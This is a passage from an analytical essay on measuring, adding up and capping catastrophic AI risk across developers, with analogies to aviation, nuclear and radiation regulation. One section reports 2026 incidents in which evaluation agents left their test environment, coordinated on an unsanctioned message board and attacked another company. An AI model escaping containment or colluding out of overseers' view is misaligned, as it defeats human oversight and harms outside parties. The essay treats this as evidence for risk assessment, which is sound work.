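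In EUROCONTROL's example, its method gave air traffic management a share of 25 accidents per billion flight hours. This was higher than the ESARR 4 target but of the same order of magnitude. Two reasonable ways of dividing a safety target therefore gave different limits for the same activity.

### When a constant rate allows more accidents

The jets in the dataset flew about 29 million hours a year. If their systems failed catastrophically once every ten million hours, the Concorde target, there would be about three such accidents a year. If traffic doubled, there would be about six, even though every aircraft still met the target.

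The number of collisions can grow faster than traffic. A hundred aircraft in one area form 4,950 possible pairs, while 200 form 19,900. If nothing else changed, doubling the traffic could roughly quadruple the number of dangerous encounters and double the risk per flight hour.

EUROCONTROL's answer is to hold the *number* of accidents steady and let the permitted rate fall:

permitted rate = permitted accidents per year ÷ expected flight hours per year

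If flight hours double, the permitted rate halves. The fatal accident rate in the dataset fell by about 4.5% a year, which would offset traffic growth of up to about 4.7% a year. If traffic grew faster, accidents would increase even though flying was becoming safer. EUROCONTROL based its 2015 example on a traffic forecast. If traffic exceeded the forecast, a target based on that forecast would permit too many accidents until somebody recalculated it.

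The FAA has instead kept its limit for each condition constant, so the permitted number of accidents grows with the benefits of flying. This is easier to defend for aviation, where most of the people in danger are passengers, than for AI, where a catastrophe could harm people whether or not they used the model.

### Which of aviation's advantages AI has

Aviation regulators could enforce these limits because each aircraft type needs a certificate, and they can demand evidence about every system on board before granting it. Frontier AI developers in the United States and the European Union don't need a comparable certificate to release a model. Amodei's proposal to let regulators block dangerous models would bring AI closer to aviation's system. But a regulator that examined one model at a time, as the FAA examines one aircraft type at a time, would still not limit the total risk from all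 developers' models.

Aviation also had past accidents from which to calculate a starting accident rate and the share due to each cause. AI developers could at least record near misses, such as users getting past a model's safeguards, much as aviation authorities count aircraft that come too close to each other. But although investigators can measure how close two aircraft came, nobody knows what fraction of safeguard failures would lead to a catastrophe.

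The parts of an aircraft can be separated, within limits, because one manufacturer is responsible for the whole design and can move wires apart or add an independent backup. An AI developer cannot control its competitors' models in this way, and Jones and colleagues found that two models can do together what neither can do alone.

*Design Safety Targets* also excludes software, the part of an aircraft that most resembles AI, from its probability calculations because the probability of a software failure can't be predicted. The FAA likewise relies on disciplined development and checking to find errors in complex systems that nobody can test exhaustively. Both the FAA's definition of outside events and EUROCONTROL's accident categories exclude deliberate attacks, so aviation offers no ready-made way to give misuse a share of the limit.

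## Turning capability thresholds and safety levels into probabilities

Like the aviation rules for software, AI developers' frameworks mostly use named levels, such as OpenAI's "High" or Anthropic's "CB-1", instead of probabilities. Adding up the risks from several developers requires numbers, such as the expected number of catastrophes per year.

### Why "High" and "CB-1" can't be added

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared the wording that three developers were using in mid-2026. The table simplifies it.

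| Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage |
| OpenAI High (biological and chemical) | Give novices meaningful help, beyond the tools available in 2021, in creating known threats |
| Anthropic CB-2 | Significantly help expert-backed teams do far more damage than COVID-19 did |
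| OpenAI Critical (biological and chemical) | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the engineering or synthesis without people |
| OpenAI High (cyber) | Automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable software flaws |
| Google DeepMind's only cyber level | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |

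These levels are ordered categories. Critical is worse than High, but nobody has defined how much worse, so two High models don't add up to one Critical model. Developers also define their levels against different baselines. OpenAI's biological level uses the tools of 2021, while Google DeepMind's cyber level uses a world without generative AI. Anthropic said in April 2026 that many models already gave "significant help" on a literal reading of its own CB-2 wording, but that this reading didn't match the risks its policy was about.

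Two models released that month show how far the levels can depart from ability. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed every step in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so in six of ten. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards. Anthropic no longer had a cyber category, so the model with the better score triggered no level at all. (Ten attempts are very few. Two successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 3% to 56%.)

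Even identical definitions would leave out most of what determines risk. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach Critical for cyber. A model at this level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The level doesn't measure how many attackers can use the model, for how long, or how often the safeguards will stop them. A Critical model that 50 vetted testers use for a month could easily be less dangerous than a High model that 100 million people use for a year. Banerjee and Raju (2026) make the general point in *CENTRY* that risk depends on the conditions of use as well as the model.

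A shared scale of ability would help with comparisons, though even a perfect one would not measure risk. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI has proposed common limits that would rely partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

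### From a level to a yearly risk

Researchers at SaferAI set out a way to bridge this gap in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). The version below follows the same logic but treats safeguards as a separate step:

1. Define the harm and the period, for example a single cyberattack that does at least $1 billion of damage, per year. Every developer has to use the same definition.
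2. Write the scenario as a chain of steps that an attacker must complete.
3. Estimate the chance of completing each step, given success in the earlier ones, first without the model and then with it. Multiply along each chain.
4. Multiply by the number of attempts per year.
5. Allow for the share of attempts that the developer's safeguards stop.
6. Give each estimate a range instead of a single value, and carry the ranges through to the result.

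If the amount of harm also varies, the calculation becomes:

added harm per year = N₁P₁H₁ − N₀P₀H₀

N is the number of attempts per year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and H the average harm from a success. The subscript 1 refers to the world with the model and 0 to the world without it. A model can therefore add risk by attracting new attackers or by making each success more damaging, even if it doesn't improve anyone's chance of success.

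The chain matters because a model may help with only some of its links. If a model raises the chance of planning a biological attack correctly from 50% to 100%, it at most doubles the chance of the whole attack, because the attacker still needs materials and laboratory skill. Some links can also be completed in more than one way. An attacker might order a pathogen's genetic material, steal a sample or find one in nature, and Anterola and colleagues warn that treating these as a single route makes success look less likely than it is.

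A developer could use the same calculation to choose its thresholds. In a fictional example from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, a model that solves 60% of Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, needs a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. The test score is a "key risk indicator" and the security level is a "key control indicator". Any two of the score, the safeguards and the tolerated risk determine the third, so an outsider who knew the score and the safeguards could in principle work out how much risk the developer was accepting. According to the framework, current methods can't reliably establish these links.

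### An illustrative case with two developers

Suppose developer A rates its model "Severe" on its own scale, and developer B rates a weaker model "Level 3". The numbers in this example are invented. The harm is a cyberattack that does at least $1 billion of damage. Each arrow leads from the chance of such an attack without the model to the chance with it.

| | Developer A, "Severe" | Developer B, "Level 3" |
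|---|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 20% → 40% | 20% → 30% |
| Taking over critical systems | 5% → 20% | 5% → 10% |
| Doing $1 billion of damage before defenders respond | 2% → 5% | 2% → 4% |
| Completing the whole attack | 0.02% → 0.40% | 0.02% → 0.12% |
| Attempts per year by people who turn to this model | 10 | 40 |
| Share of attempts that get past the safeguards | 10% | 25% |
| Added attacks per year | 0.0038 | 0.0100 |

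For developer A, the last row is 10 × 10% × (0.40% − 0.02%), or about one added attack in 260 years. For developer B, it is one in 100 years. B has the less capable model but adds more than twice the risk, because more attackers turn to it and its safeguards fail more often. The calculation assumes that attackers carry on without the model's help when its safeguards block them, and that neither model attracts new attackers. It also assigns each attempt to only one model, so the two developers don't count the same attack twice.

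Suppose that three inputs for each developer could each be wrong by a factor of three in either direction: the number of attempts, the increase in the chance of success, and the share that get past safeguards. If all three were wrong by that much in the same direction, the result would be wrong by a factor of 27, but this is unlikely if the errors are independent. Analysts usually estimate the combined error with Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each input, calculates the result and repeats this thousands of times. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the result would be within a factor of about seven of the central estimate nine times out of ten.

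| | Central estimate, per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 0.38% | 0.06% to 2.5% |
| Developer B | 1.0% | 0.15% to 6.7% |
| Both, if A's errors are unrelated to B's | – | 0.4% to 8% |
| Both, if A and B make the same errors | 1.4% | 0.2% to 9% |

These figures have the same unit, so a regulator can combine them, which it could never do with "Severe" and "Level 3".

### SaferAI's cyber risk models

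Real attempts to convert capability thresholds and safety levels into probabilities are recent. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, identifies only a small number of publications as a foundation for the field. SaferAI's first pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), linked one test to one input of a risk model.

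Later that year, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine complete models of scenarios ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable state agencies. For each, they estimated the number of attackers, the number of attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage in dollars.

For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, the researchers recruited nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached. Each expert looked at hacking tasks of increasing difficulty and estimated how an AI that could complete them would change each input. Each made 50 estimates, giving a range and a reason for every one. The experts then discussed their answers and estimated again.

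Repeating this for all nine scenarios would have taken too long, so the researchers also had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different experts. They compared its answers with the human ones on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiplied, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated one.

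The other eight scenarios rely on the simulated experts for the effect of AI, though one human expert checked their answers for implausible values. The best AI of autumn 2025 increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The researchers attribute the reductions partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools would hinder attackers, and partly to the narrow ranges those experts gave, which cut off the high values in the original estimates. The second cause is a product of the method, so that part of the reduction isn't evidence that AI makes anyone safer.

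Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published them so that experts could see where they disagree.

### A dollar figure for public access

Anterola and colleagues tried to estimate the harm, in dollars, from a whole level of AI capability. They started from an estimate that cybercrime without AI costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divided this among ten kinds of attack, estimated what would change if a model as capable as Mythos Preview were available to the public, and arrived at $67.9 billion of added harm per year.

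About 73% of this comes from common crimes such as phishing and simple malware. The calculation assumes that defenders gain nothing from AI, although the researchers think defensive AI is most advanced against these crimes. If it prevented three-quarters of the added harm from common crimes, the total would fall to about $31 billion.

The researchers also calculated that, to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, a developer's restrictions would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public model would give them. They call this a target for auditors to test, because nobody has shown that any real restricted-access system achieves it.

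They chose most of the inputs themselves, including how much each kind of restriction helps. One conclusion doesn't depend much on these choices. If the starting figure were $100 billion instead of $500 billion, public access would still add nearly $14 billion a year, well above $1 billion. But this is an average made up mostly of small crimes, so it can't be compared directly with the chance of a single billion-dollar attack. A regulator concerned with catastrophes would need to estimate that chance separately.

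### Estimates of biological risk

When the same researchers applied their method to biological weapons, they did not produce a numerical estimate of the risk. The chain of steps was clear enough, but most tests measure knowledge, and few measure whether AI helps people prepare or release a pathogen. The researchers also did not estimate the number of attackers or deaths.

Another approach is to ask experts for the probability directly. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records. The median specialist put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. It fell to 0.4% on the assumption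 that AI models were also better protected and screening of orders for synthetic genetic material was mandatory.

The survey produced a probability without needing a value for each step, but this makes it harder to find out why two experts disagree. It does show that risk can depend on much more than an AI's ability, since the median specialist thought safeguards would remove most of the added risk without changing that ability.

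### One model, one level of ability or all AI

The increase from 0.3% to 1.5% is for a world in which AI has reached a certain ability. If twelve developers had such a model and each reported the full increase of 1.2 percentage points, the sum would be 14.4 percentage points, although the specialists estimated an increase of 1.2 points for the world as a whole. The cyber studies have the same limitation, because they estimate what attackers could do with AI of a given ability, not what they would do with one developer's product.

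*Probabilistic risk assessment*, which nuclear engineers use to trace possible accidents and calculate their probabilities, is closer to what is needed to add up developers' risks. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for assessing a single AI system. The assessor traces how each of the system's abilities, areas of knowledge and means of access to tools could lead to harm, and records the evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

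Wisakanto and colleagues argue that AI assessors should use broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because there are no accident records from which to calculate exact probabilities. These bands can be added, so if each of twelve developers had a yearly risk between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, the sum would be between 1.2% and 12%. But the researchers also explain that an AI system is harder to assess than a power station because engineers can't break it into parts with known failure rates, as they can with a station, and it may fail in ways nobody anticipated.

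The largest expert study covers AI as a whole. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk over three rounds. Each rated only the risks within their expertise. They defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. If governments and companies took no new measures, the average estimated probability of catastrophe by 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was highest for "dangerous capabilities", at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks, at 21.0%. With practical, cost-effective measures, both estimates fell to about 12%.

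Adding these figures would be a mistake. The 18 risks would sum to at least 180%, which can't be a probability. Treating them as independent would give at least an 85% chance of one or more catastrophes, but Saeri and colleagues did not ask for that probability and expect the risks to be correlated. The categories also overlap, since an AI that helped someone make a biological weapon could fall into both of the top two.

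A regulator also cannot divide the figures among developers. The figures include harms from the companies, governments and individuals that use AI, and the study gives no way to separate one model's share. The researchers describe the figures as summaries of what experts believe, not measured frequencies.

The table shows what each kind of estimate would need before it could enter a sum across developers.

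| Study | What the estimate covers | What a sum would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues | One type of cyberattack, with AI of a given ability | Each developer's share of attackers, and its safeguards |
| Anterola and colleagues | Ten types of cyberattack, with public access to a given ability | The same, plus a separate estimate for catastrophic attacks |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Human-caused epidemics, worldwide | Each developer's share of the increase |
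| Wisakanto and colleagues | One AI system | A common definition of harm, and an allowance for overlap with other systems |
| Saeri and colleagues | All AI, one kind of risk at a time | A way to separate both the risks and the developers |

### How nuclear regulators use near-accidents

Reactor cores have melted too rarely for regulators to check a risk estimate by counting meltdowns. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore also studies accident precursors, which are events that could have led to a meltdown but didn't.

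Suppose a storm cuts off a nuclear plant's outside power and one of its two backup generators fails to start. The second works, and nothing else happens. Analysts enter the event into the plant's risk model as having happened and calculate the probability that it would have led to severe core damage. If that probability is at least one in a million, the event counts as a precursor, and if it is at least one in 1,000, as a significant precursor.

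Adding up these probabilities gives a second estimate of the accident rate. If a hypothetical 1,000 reactor-years produced one event with a 1-in-100 chance of core damage and ten with a 1-in-1,000 chance each, the total would be 0.02, or one accident per 50,000 reactor-years. If the original risk assessments had predicted one per million reactor-years, analysts would know that something was wrong with those assessments.

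The programme's first report, published in 1982, found such a gap. For 1969 to 1979, it estimated a rate of severe core damage of about once every 220 to 600 reactor-years. Rasmussen's study had estimated a meltdown about once every 20,000 reactor-years. A few serious events accounted for much of the difference, including the 1975 fire at Browns Ferry and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and the industry argued that the new estimate was much too high. Precursors are also only a partly independent check, because the number of events comes from experience but the chance that each would have become an accident still comes from a model.

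### What the agent incidents of 2026 could contribute

Researchers could now study some AI incidents in this way. In July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* calls the incident a sign of growing risk. InfoCom mentions a later case in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task.

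The incidents are direct evidence about some steps in a loss-of-control scenario. Before July, an analyst might have given a near-zero probability to agents getting out of a test environment and attacking another company, but that estimate is no longer reasonable.

Turning the incidents into a frequency is harder. The 700 agents were working together, so the attack should count as one event, not 700. A rate based on one event is very uncertain, as EUROCONTROL found with aircraft accidents. Analysts would also need to know how many hours agents had run without incident at every developer, and under what restrictions.

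Better monitoring also complicates the comparison. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. A developer that watches its agents this closely will probably find more incidents than one that doesn't, so the more careful company could look more dangerous if regulators simply counted reports.

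The biggest gap is in estimating how likely an incident is to become a catastrophe. Suppose all developers together have ten serious agent incidents in a year. If each had a 1-in-10,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, the yearly risk from such incidents would be 0.1%. But if experts could only place that chance somewhere between one in a million and one in 100, the yearly risk would be anywhere from 0.001% to about 10%. Nuclear analysts can use a model of the plant to identify which further failures would have caused a meltdown, but AI analysts would first have to agree on which further safeguards would have had to fail.

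A shared record of accidents would still be useful, because accidents inside different companies are mostly separate events and their frequencies can be added more safely than estimates of misuse. Developers could report every case in which an agent left its permitted environment, how long it took someone to notice, and what stopped it. Over several years, these reports would show whether incidents per hour of use were rising or falling, even if nobody could say how many would end in disaster.

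### The objection from false precision

A critic could reasonably conclude from a tenfold gap between the estimates of human and simulated experts that nobody should add such numbers. A total of 1.4% looks like a measurement, and people may forget that it is based on guesses.

In a critique of safety frameworks from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Collman and colleagues raise the deeper worry that existing frameworks imply more confidence than developers can justify. Calculating a risk from the same thresholds could make this overconfidence worse, because the calculation includes only the scenarios somebody has thought of. If half the danger comes from scenarios nobody has listed, a perfect calculation for the listed ones will give only half the true risk. Collman and colleagues still want developers to publish numbers.

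One reply, which SaferAI has made in criticising the frameworks, is that thresholds and safeguards already imply a probability that the developer accepts. A developer that refuses to write down a number is still making this judgement, but hiding it.

The reply is right about what developers accept, but it doesn't show that anyone knows the actual risk. A company may sincerely tolerate a risk of no more than 1 in 1,000 while running a risk of 1 in 50. Adding up implied tolerances would give the total risk developers think they are accepting, which could be far from the total the public faces.

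The objection is also weaker against comparisons than against totals, as at Canvey. An estimate can be good enough to show which safeguard would help most but far too uncertain to show whether the total risk is above 1%. It would be sensible to publish totals with their ranges and assumptions, and to treat a total without them as nearly worthless.

### Errors that developers share

Whether the developers' errors are related made little difference with two developers, but it matters a great deal with twelve. Suppose each has the same central estimate and sevenfold uncertainty in either direction, so the top of each range is about 45 times the bottom. If the errors are independent, some estimates will be too high and others too low, so the top of the range for the total will be only about four times the bottom. If all twelve make the same error, the errors won't cancel out, and the top will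 still be about 45 times the bottom.

Shared errors seem more likely for AI. Developers may estimate the number of attackers from the same crime statistics, test their models on the same hacking tasks and consult the same few experts. In the calculation by Anterola and colleagues, every dollar figure is proportional to the $500 billion starting estimate. If twelve developers used that estimate, they would all share any error in it.

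An analyst can allow for this by drawing one value for each shared input in every round of the simulation and using it for all developers. Murray and colleagues do something similar within each scenario, taking all the inputs in a round from a single expert so that someone who is pessimistic about one input remains pessimistic about the rest. Drawing each input separately would make the total look more certain than it is.

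Wide ranges also raise the average total risk above the sum of the central estimates. In the two-developer example, the central estimates add up to 1.4% a year, but the average over all possible values is about 2.7%, because the high values are much further from the centre than the low ones. This average is the expected number of attacks per year, whether or not the developers' errors are shared. A regulator who collected only central estimates would therefore put the expected number at about half of what the developers' own ranges implied.

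## Setting a collective limit and dividing it among developers

Even if regulators could estimate each developer's risk well enough to add up the estimates, they would still need a limit on the total and a rule for dividing it among developers. No published proposal appears to include both for catastrophic risk from AI. A few include one, and the only plans that include both limit something other than risk.

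### Proposals for a limit

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, by researchers at SaferAI, comes close to dividing a collective limit among developers. It defines risk tolerance as the total risk society accepts, which the researchers would like regulators to set democratically. But in their example, the tolerance becomes a "budget" that developers may "spend" on different capabilities. A developer focusing on coding could allocate more of its budget to the risk of cyberattacks.

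The example divides a budget among one developer's capabilities without explaining where that developer got the budget. If it is society's whole tolerance, none is left for a second developer, and giving every developer the same budget would raise the total above what society agreed to. One of SaferAI's sample tolerances is similarly ambiguous. It allows a chance of no more than 10% a year that "an LLM" (a large language model) helps somebody damage critical infrastructure, where "an LLM" could mean any model in the world or only the one a developer is about to train.

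SaferAI seems to have written the definition for society and the example for companies acting without a regulator. To connect the two, a regulator would first have to divide society's tolerance among developers, and each developer would then divide its share among capabilities.

Koessler and colleagues want regulators to set limits, and argue that regulators also have better incentives than companies, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people outside the company. They add that nobody has all the information, because companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about malicious actors and society's weak points. No company could therefore calculate the total risk of misuse. But Koessler and colleagues describe limits that apply to a company's decision to develop or release a system, and do not propose a ceiling on the total risk across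 companies.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) includes simultaneous and cascading failures of several models in its definition of intolerable risk. It recommends testing how models interact, but leaves it to governments and developers to set the limit.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025) for limiting the yearly risk of human extinction to somewhere between one in 100 million and one in a billion. His starting point is nuclear power, where he treats a yearly meltdown risk of one in ten million as tolerable, and he wants a stricter figure for extinction. He concludes that today's AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, which implies a present risk of very roughly 1 in 1,000 a year. With eight billion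 people alive, his looser limit of one in 100 million would mean 80 expected deaths a year.

Russell's starting point is much stricter than actual regulation. The US benchmark for severe damage to a reactor core is one in 10,000 per reactor-year, a thousand times looser than his figure for a meltdown. Applying his ratios to that benchmark would give an extinction limit between one in 100,000 and one in a million. But Russell treats extinction as only ten to a hundred times worse than a meltdown, which is surely too low.

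A limit on extinction risk covers all developers together, because humanity can die out only once. Russell does not say how to divide it. If twelve developers shared his looser limit equally, each would be allowed a risk of one in 1.2 billion, and none could show with present methods that it met that figure. In practice, his standard would act as a ban until someone found a way to prove that a system was safe. He also told NDTV that governments should set acceptable levels of risk "for each type of consequence", which would divide risk by kind of harm rather than by company.

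The closest proposal to a collective cap with a rule for dividing it is a plan for computing power. In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project recommends a scenario in which the US and Chinese governments help delay superintelligence until 2040. According to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), countries in the scenario cap their total production of robots and computing power, auction permits, and let companies trade them. Citizens receive the revenue as a dividend. Rodriguez and Cox say the cap limits growth to one doubling a year.

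Computing power is easy to measure, but Koessler and colleagues call it a very imperfect proxy for risk. Two developers with the same number of chips can have very different safeguards, and better algorithms can produce a more dangerous model with the same chips. If the cap doubled every year, it would allow about a thousand times as much computing power after ten years. Such a cap would probably slow the growth of risk but wouldn't keep risk below any stated level.

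*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) also proposes a market-based scheme, but one meant to make AI more efficient, accessible and sustainable. Ziosi and colleagues deliberately listed open problems without proposing solutions.

### A total dose and a lower limit for each source

Radiation protection has long combined a limit on a person's total dose with a lower limit for each source. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, lists the International Commission on Radiological Protection among the bodies that shape nuclear safety rules. The Commission recommends that a member of the public receive no more than 1 millisievert a year from all regulated sources together. A millisievert is a unit of radiation dose that reflects the expected harm to health. The limit excludes medical treatment and natural background radiation, which averages about 2.4 millisieverts a year worldwide. By the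 Commission's estimates, a dose of 1 millisievert carries a lifetime risk of serious harm, mostly fatal cancer, of roughly 1 in 20,000.

If one plant were allowed to use the whole limit, any dose from a second could put a person living nearby over it. Regulators therefore set a lower figure for each source, called a dose constraint. For the disposal of radioactive waste, the Commission recommends no more than about 0.3 millisieverts a year. Britain uses 0.3 for each new source and 0.5 for each site. The site figure covers neighbouring sources even if they have different owners, so a company can't gain a second allowance by selling half its site.

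The constraint also lets a regulator license one plant without knowing the exact dose from every other plant, now or in the future. It leaves a margin, but it doesn't guarantee that the total stays within the limit. Someone exposed to three sources at the constraint would receive 0.9 millisieverts, and a fourth would raise that to 1.2. This rarely matters because the dose falls with distance, and few people live close to several sources. Operators must also keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, so most doses are well below the constraint.

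Behrens and Özcan report that food regulators likewise use both acceptable daily intakes and maximum residue limits. The acceptable daily intake of a chemical covers everything a person eats, while a residue limit applies to a particular food.

Twelve AI developers could not each have 30% of a collective limit, because everyone is exposed to all twelve, wherever they live, and the shares would total 360%. The shares would have to add up to no more than 100%. Radiation inspectors can check their estimates with instruments, but nobody can check an estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe that way.

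### Six ways to divide 1 in 1,000

Suppose that society sets a collective limit of a 1-in-1,000 chance of an AI catastrophe per year, and that twelve developers' risks are separate and small enough to add. The table applies six rules for dividing this limit, inspired by practice in other industries and environmental markets. The limit and the facts about the developers are invented.

| Rule | Assumed facts | Share of the limit per year |
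|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | None needed | 1 in 12,000 each |
| Capability | Each of the four leading developers gets three times as much as each of the other eight | 1 in 6,667 for each leader, 1 in 20,000 for each of the rest |
| Computing power | Three developers have 60% of it | 1 in 5,000 for each of the three, 1 in 22,500 for each of the rest |
| Use | Three developers have 80% of it | 1 in 3,750 for each of the three, 1 in 45,000 for each of the rest |
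| Cost of reduction | Six developers can reduce risk at a fifth of what it costs the other six | 1 in 24,000 where reduction is cheap, 1 in 8,000 where it is expensive |
| Auction or trade | Depends on the bids | Whatever each developer buys, adding up to 1 in 1,000 |

**Equal shares** are simple and favour small developers. A company with 100 million users gets the same allowance as one with a million, so it has to be much safer per user. A company could game the rule by splitting in two. If the regulator then recalculated for thirteen developers, each share would fall to 1 in 13,000, but the two halves would together have 1 in 6,500, and every other developer's allowance would shrink slightly. Counting companies under common ownership as one developer would help, much as Britain's site constraint applies regardless of who owns each source.

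Allocating shares of the limit by capability favours the leading developers, on the grounds that the most capable models bring the largest benefits and are the hardest to make safe. But it also gives a larger allowance to whoever builds the most dangerous model. A developer would want high test scores when the regulator set its share and low scores when the regulator estimated its risk. Using the same tests for both would reduce the incentive to cheat in either direction.

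A rule that divides the limit according to **computing power** is easy to apply because the regulator can count chips. But it favours companies that can afford the most hardware over those that find more efficient methods. A developer could also raise its share by buying chips and leaving them idle.

**Shares by use** suit harms that grow with the number of users, such as accidents in customers' hands, but are poorly suited to accidents during training, which can happen before a model has any users. In the present market, this rule would concentrate most of the allowance in a few companies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies provide the models behind over 80% of deployments. Developers could also inflate their shares by giving away their products or counting automated queries as customers.

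The rule based on the **cost of reduction** aims to reach the limit as cheaply as possible. Suppose twelve developers each start with a risk of 1 in 8,000, so that the total is 1.5 in 1,000 and has to fall by a third. Each one-in-a-million reduction in risk costs $1 million at six of the developers and $5 million at the other six. Cutting everyone to an equal share of the limit would cost $1.5 billion, while having the first six make all the cuts would cost $500 million.

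Jongejan preferred this principle for Dutch chemical plants but thought it too complicated to apply. The principle favours developers for whom further safety is expensive. Some of them will have already made the cheap improvements, but others may have chosen a design that is hard to make safe, and the principle gives both the same allowance. Every developer also has a reason to exaggerate its costs.

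In an **auction**, the regulator wouldn't need to know those costs. It could sell 1,000 permits, each allowing a one-in-a-million risk per year, and the developers for whom reducing risk is most expensive would bid the most. If it gave out equal shares for free and allowed **trade**, the same developers would buy permits from the others. Auctions raise money for the public but favour rich companies, while free permits favour existing developers unless the regulator keeps some for newcomers. In either case, a wealthy company could buy more permits than it needed in order to keep a competitor out.

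Equal shares with a rule about common ownership would probably be the best starting point. They are wasteful, but the regulator could apply them without relying on information that developers have reason to distort. Aviation also began with equal shares for its assumed 100 failure conditions, and Vrijling's formula gives equal shares to Dutch chemical plants.

A regulator could also divide the limit by type of harm, but this could prohibit an activity whose total risk is within the overall limit. Koessler and colleagues describe how US rules for rocket launches once set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast. Regulators later replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million. A launch with a risk of 60 in a million from debris and none from the other two dangers would be allowed under the new rule but not the old one, even though the old limits allowed a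 total of 90 in a million. Similarly, under a single limit, a developer with strong protection against biological misuse could accept more cyber risk. Separate limits make sense if society wants to be especially strict about one kind of harm, such as extinction.

### Trading risk and trading emissions

Markets for pollution permits can work because inspectors can measure what comes out of a chimney or calculate it from the fuel a plant burns. If a company emits more than its permits cover, a regulator can fine it and make it cut more the following year. For a gas such as carbon dioxide, which mixes through the whole atmosphere, cutting a tonne later makes up for most of the harm from an extra tonne emitted now.

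A market in catastrophic risk would have neither advantage. Suppose a developer holds 83 permits, estimates its own risk at 40 in a million, and sells the other 43. If its true risk is 83 in a million, the sale lets the buyer add 43 in a million to the total even though the seller hasn't reduced its own risk. The number of permits hasn't changed, so the regulator's records would still show the industry within its limit.

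Experience would not reveal the mistake either. A developer would get through ten years without a catastrophe 99.92% of the time if its yearly risk were 83 in a million, and 99.96% of the time if it were 40 in a million. Evidence that the estimate was wrong would come only after the catastrophe, when buying extra permits could not reverse it.

The market would also tend to attract the wrong sellers, because developers that underestimate their risk would think they had permits to spare. Such developers are already more likely to release models, and trade would add a financial reason to be optimistic about risk.

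Tradable risk permits have to be interchangeable, but the same probability of catastrophe can mean a thousand deaths at one developer and a million at another. Selling a permit can also make simultaneous failures more likely if the buyer relies on the same flawed training method as several competitors.

A regulator could partly address this by approving each sale only after verifying that the seller has added a specific new safeguard, and by requiring the seller to give up two permits for every one the buyer receives. It could also cap how many permits any one developer may hold, much as a dose constraint limits exposure from a single radiation source. These conditions would remove many of the savings that make trade attractive. Trade is easier to defend for frequent and recoverable harms such as ordinary fraud, where regulators could check estimates against actual losses and victims could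 receive compensation.

### Insurance and its limits

Governments could charge developers for the risk they create instead of capping it. A developer with a 1-in-12,000 chance per year of causing $1 trillion of damage creates expected harm of about $83 million a year. If it had to pay that amount, it would have a reason to adopt any safeguard that cost less than the expected harm it prevented.

Insurance is one way to charge for risk. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, give the example of commercial property owners who faced higher premiums in areas prone to natural disasters. Some installed new roofs and made other improvements to get better rates. An insurer might similarly charge lower premiums to AI developers with better security. Tomei and colleagues don't claim that market forces alone can protect society.

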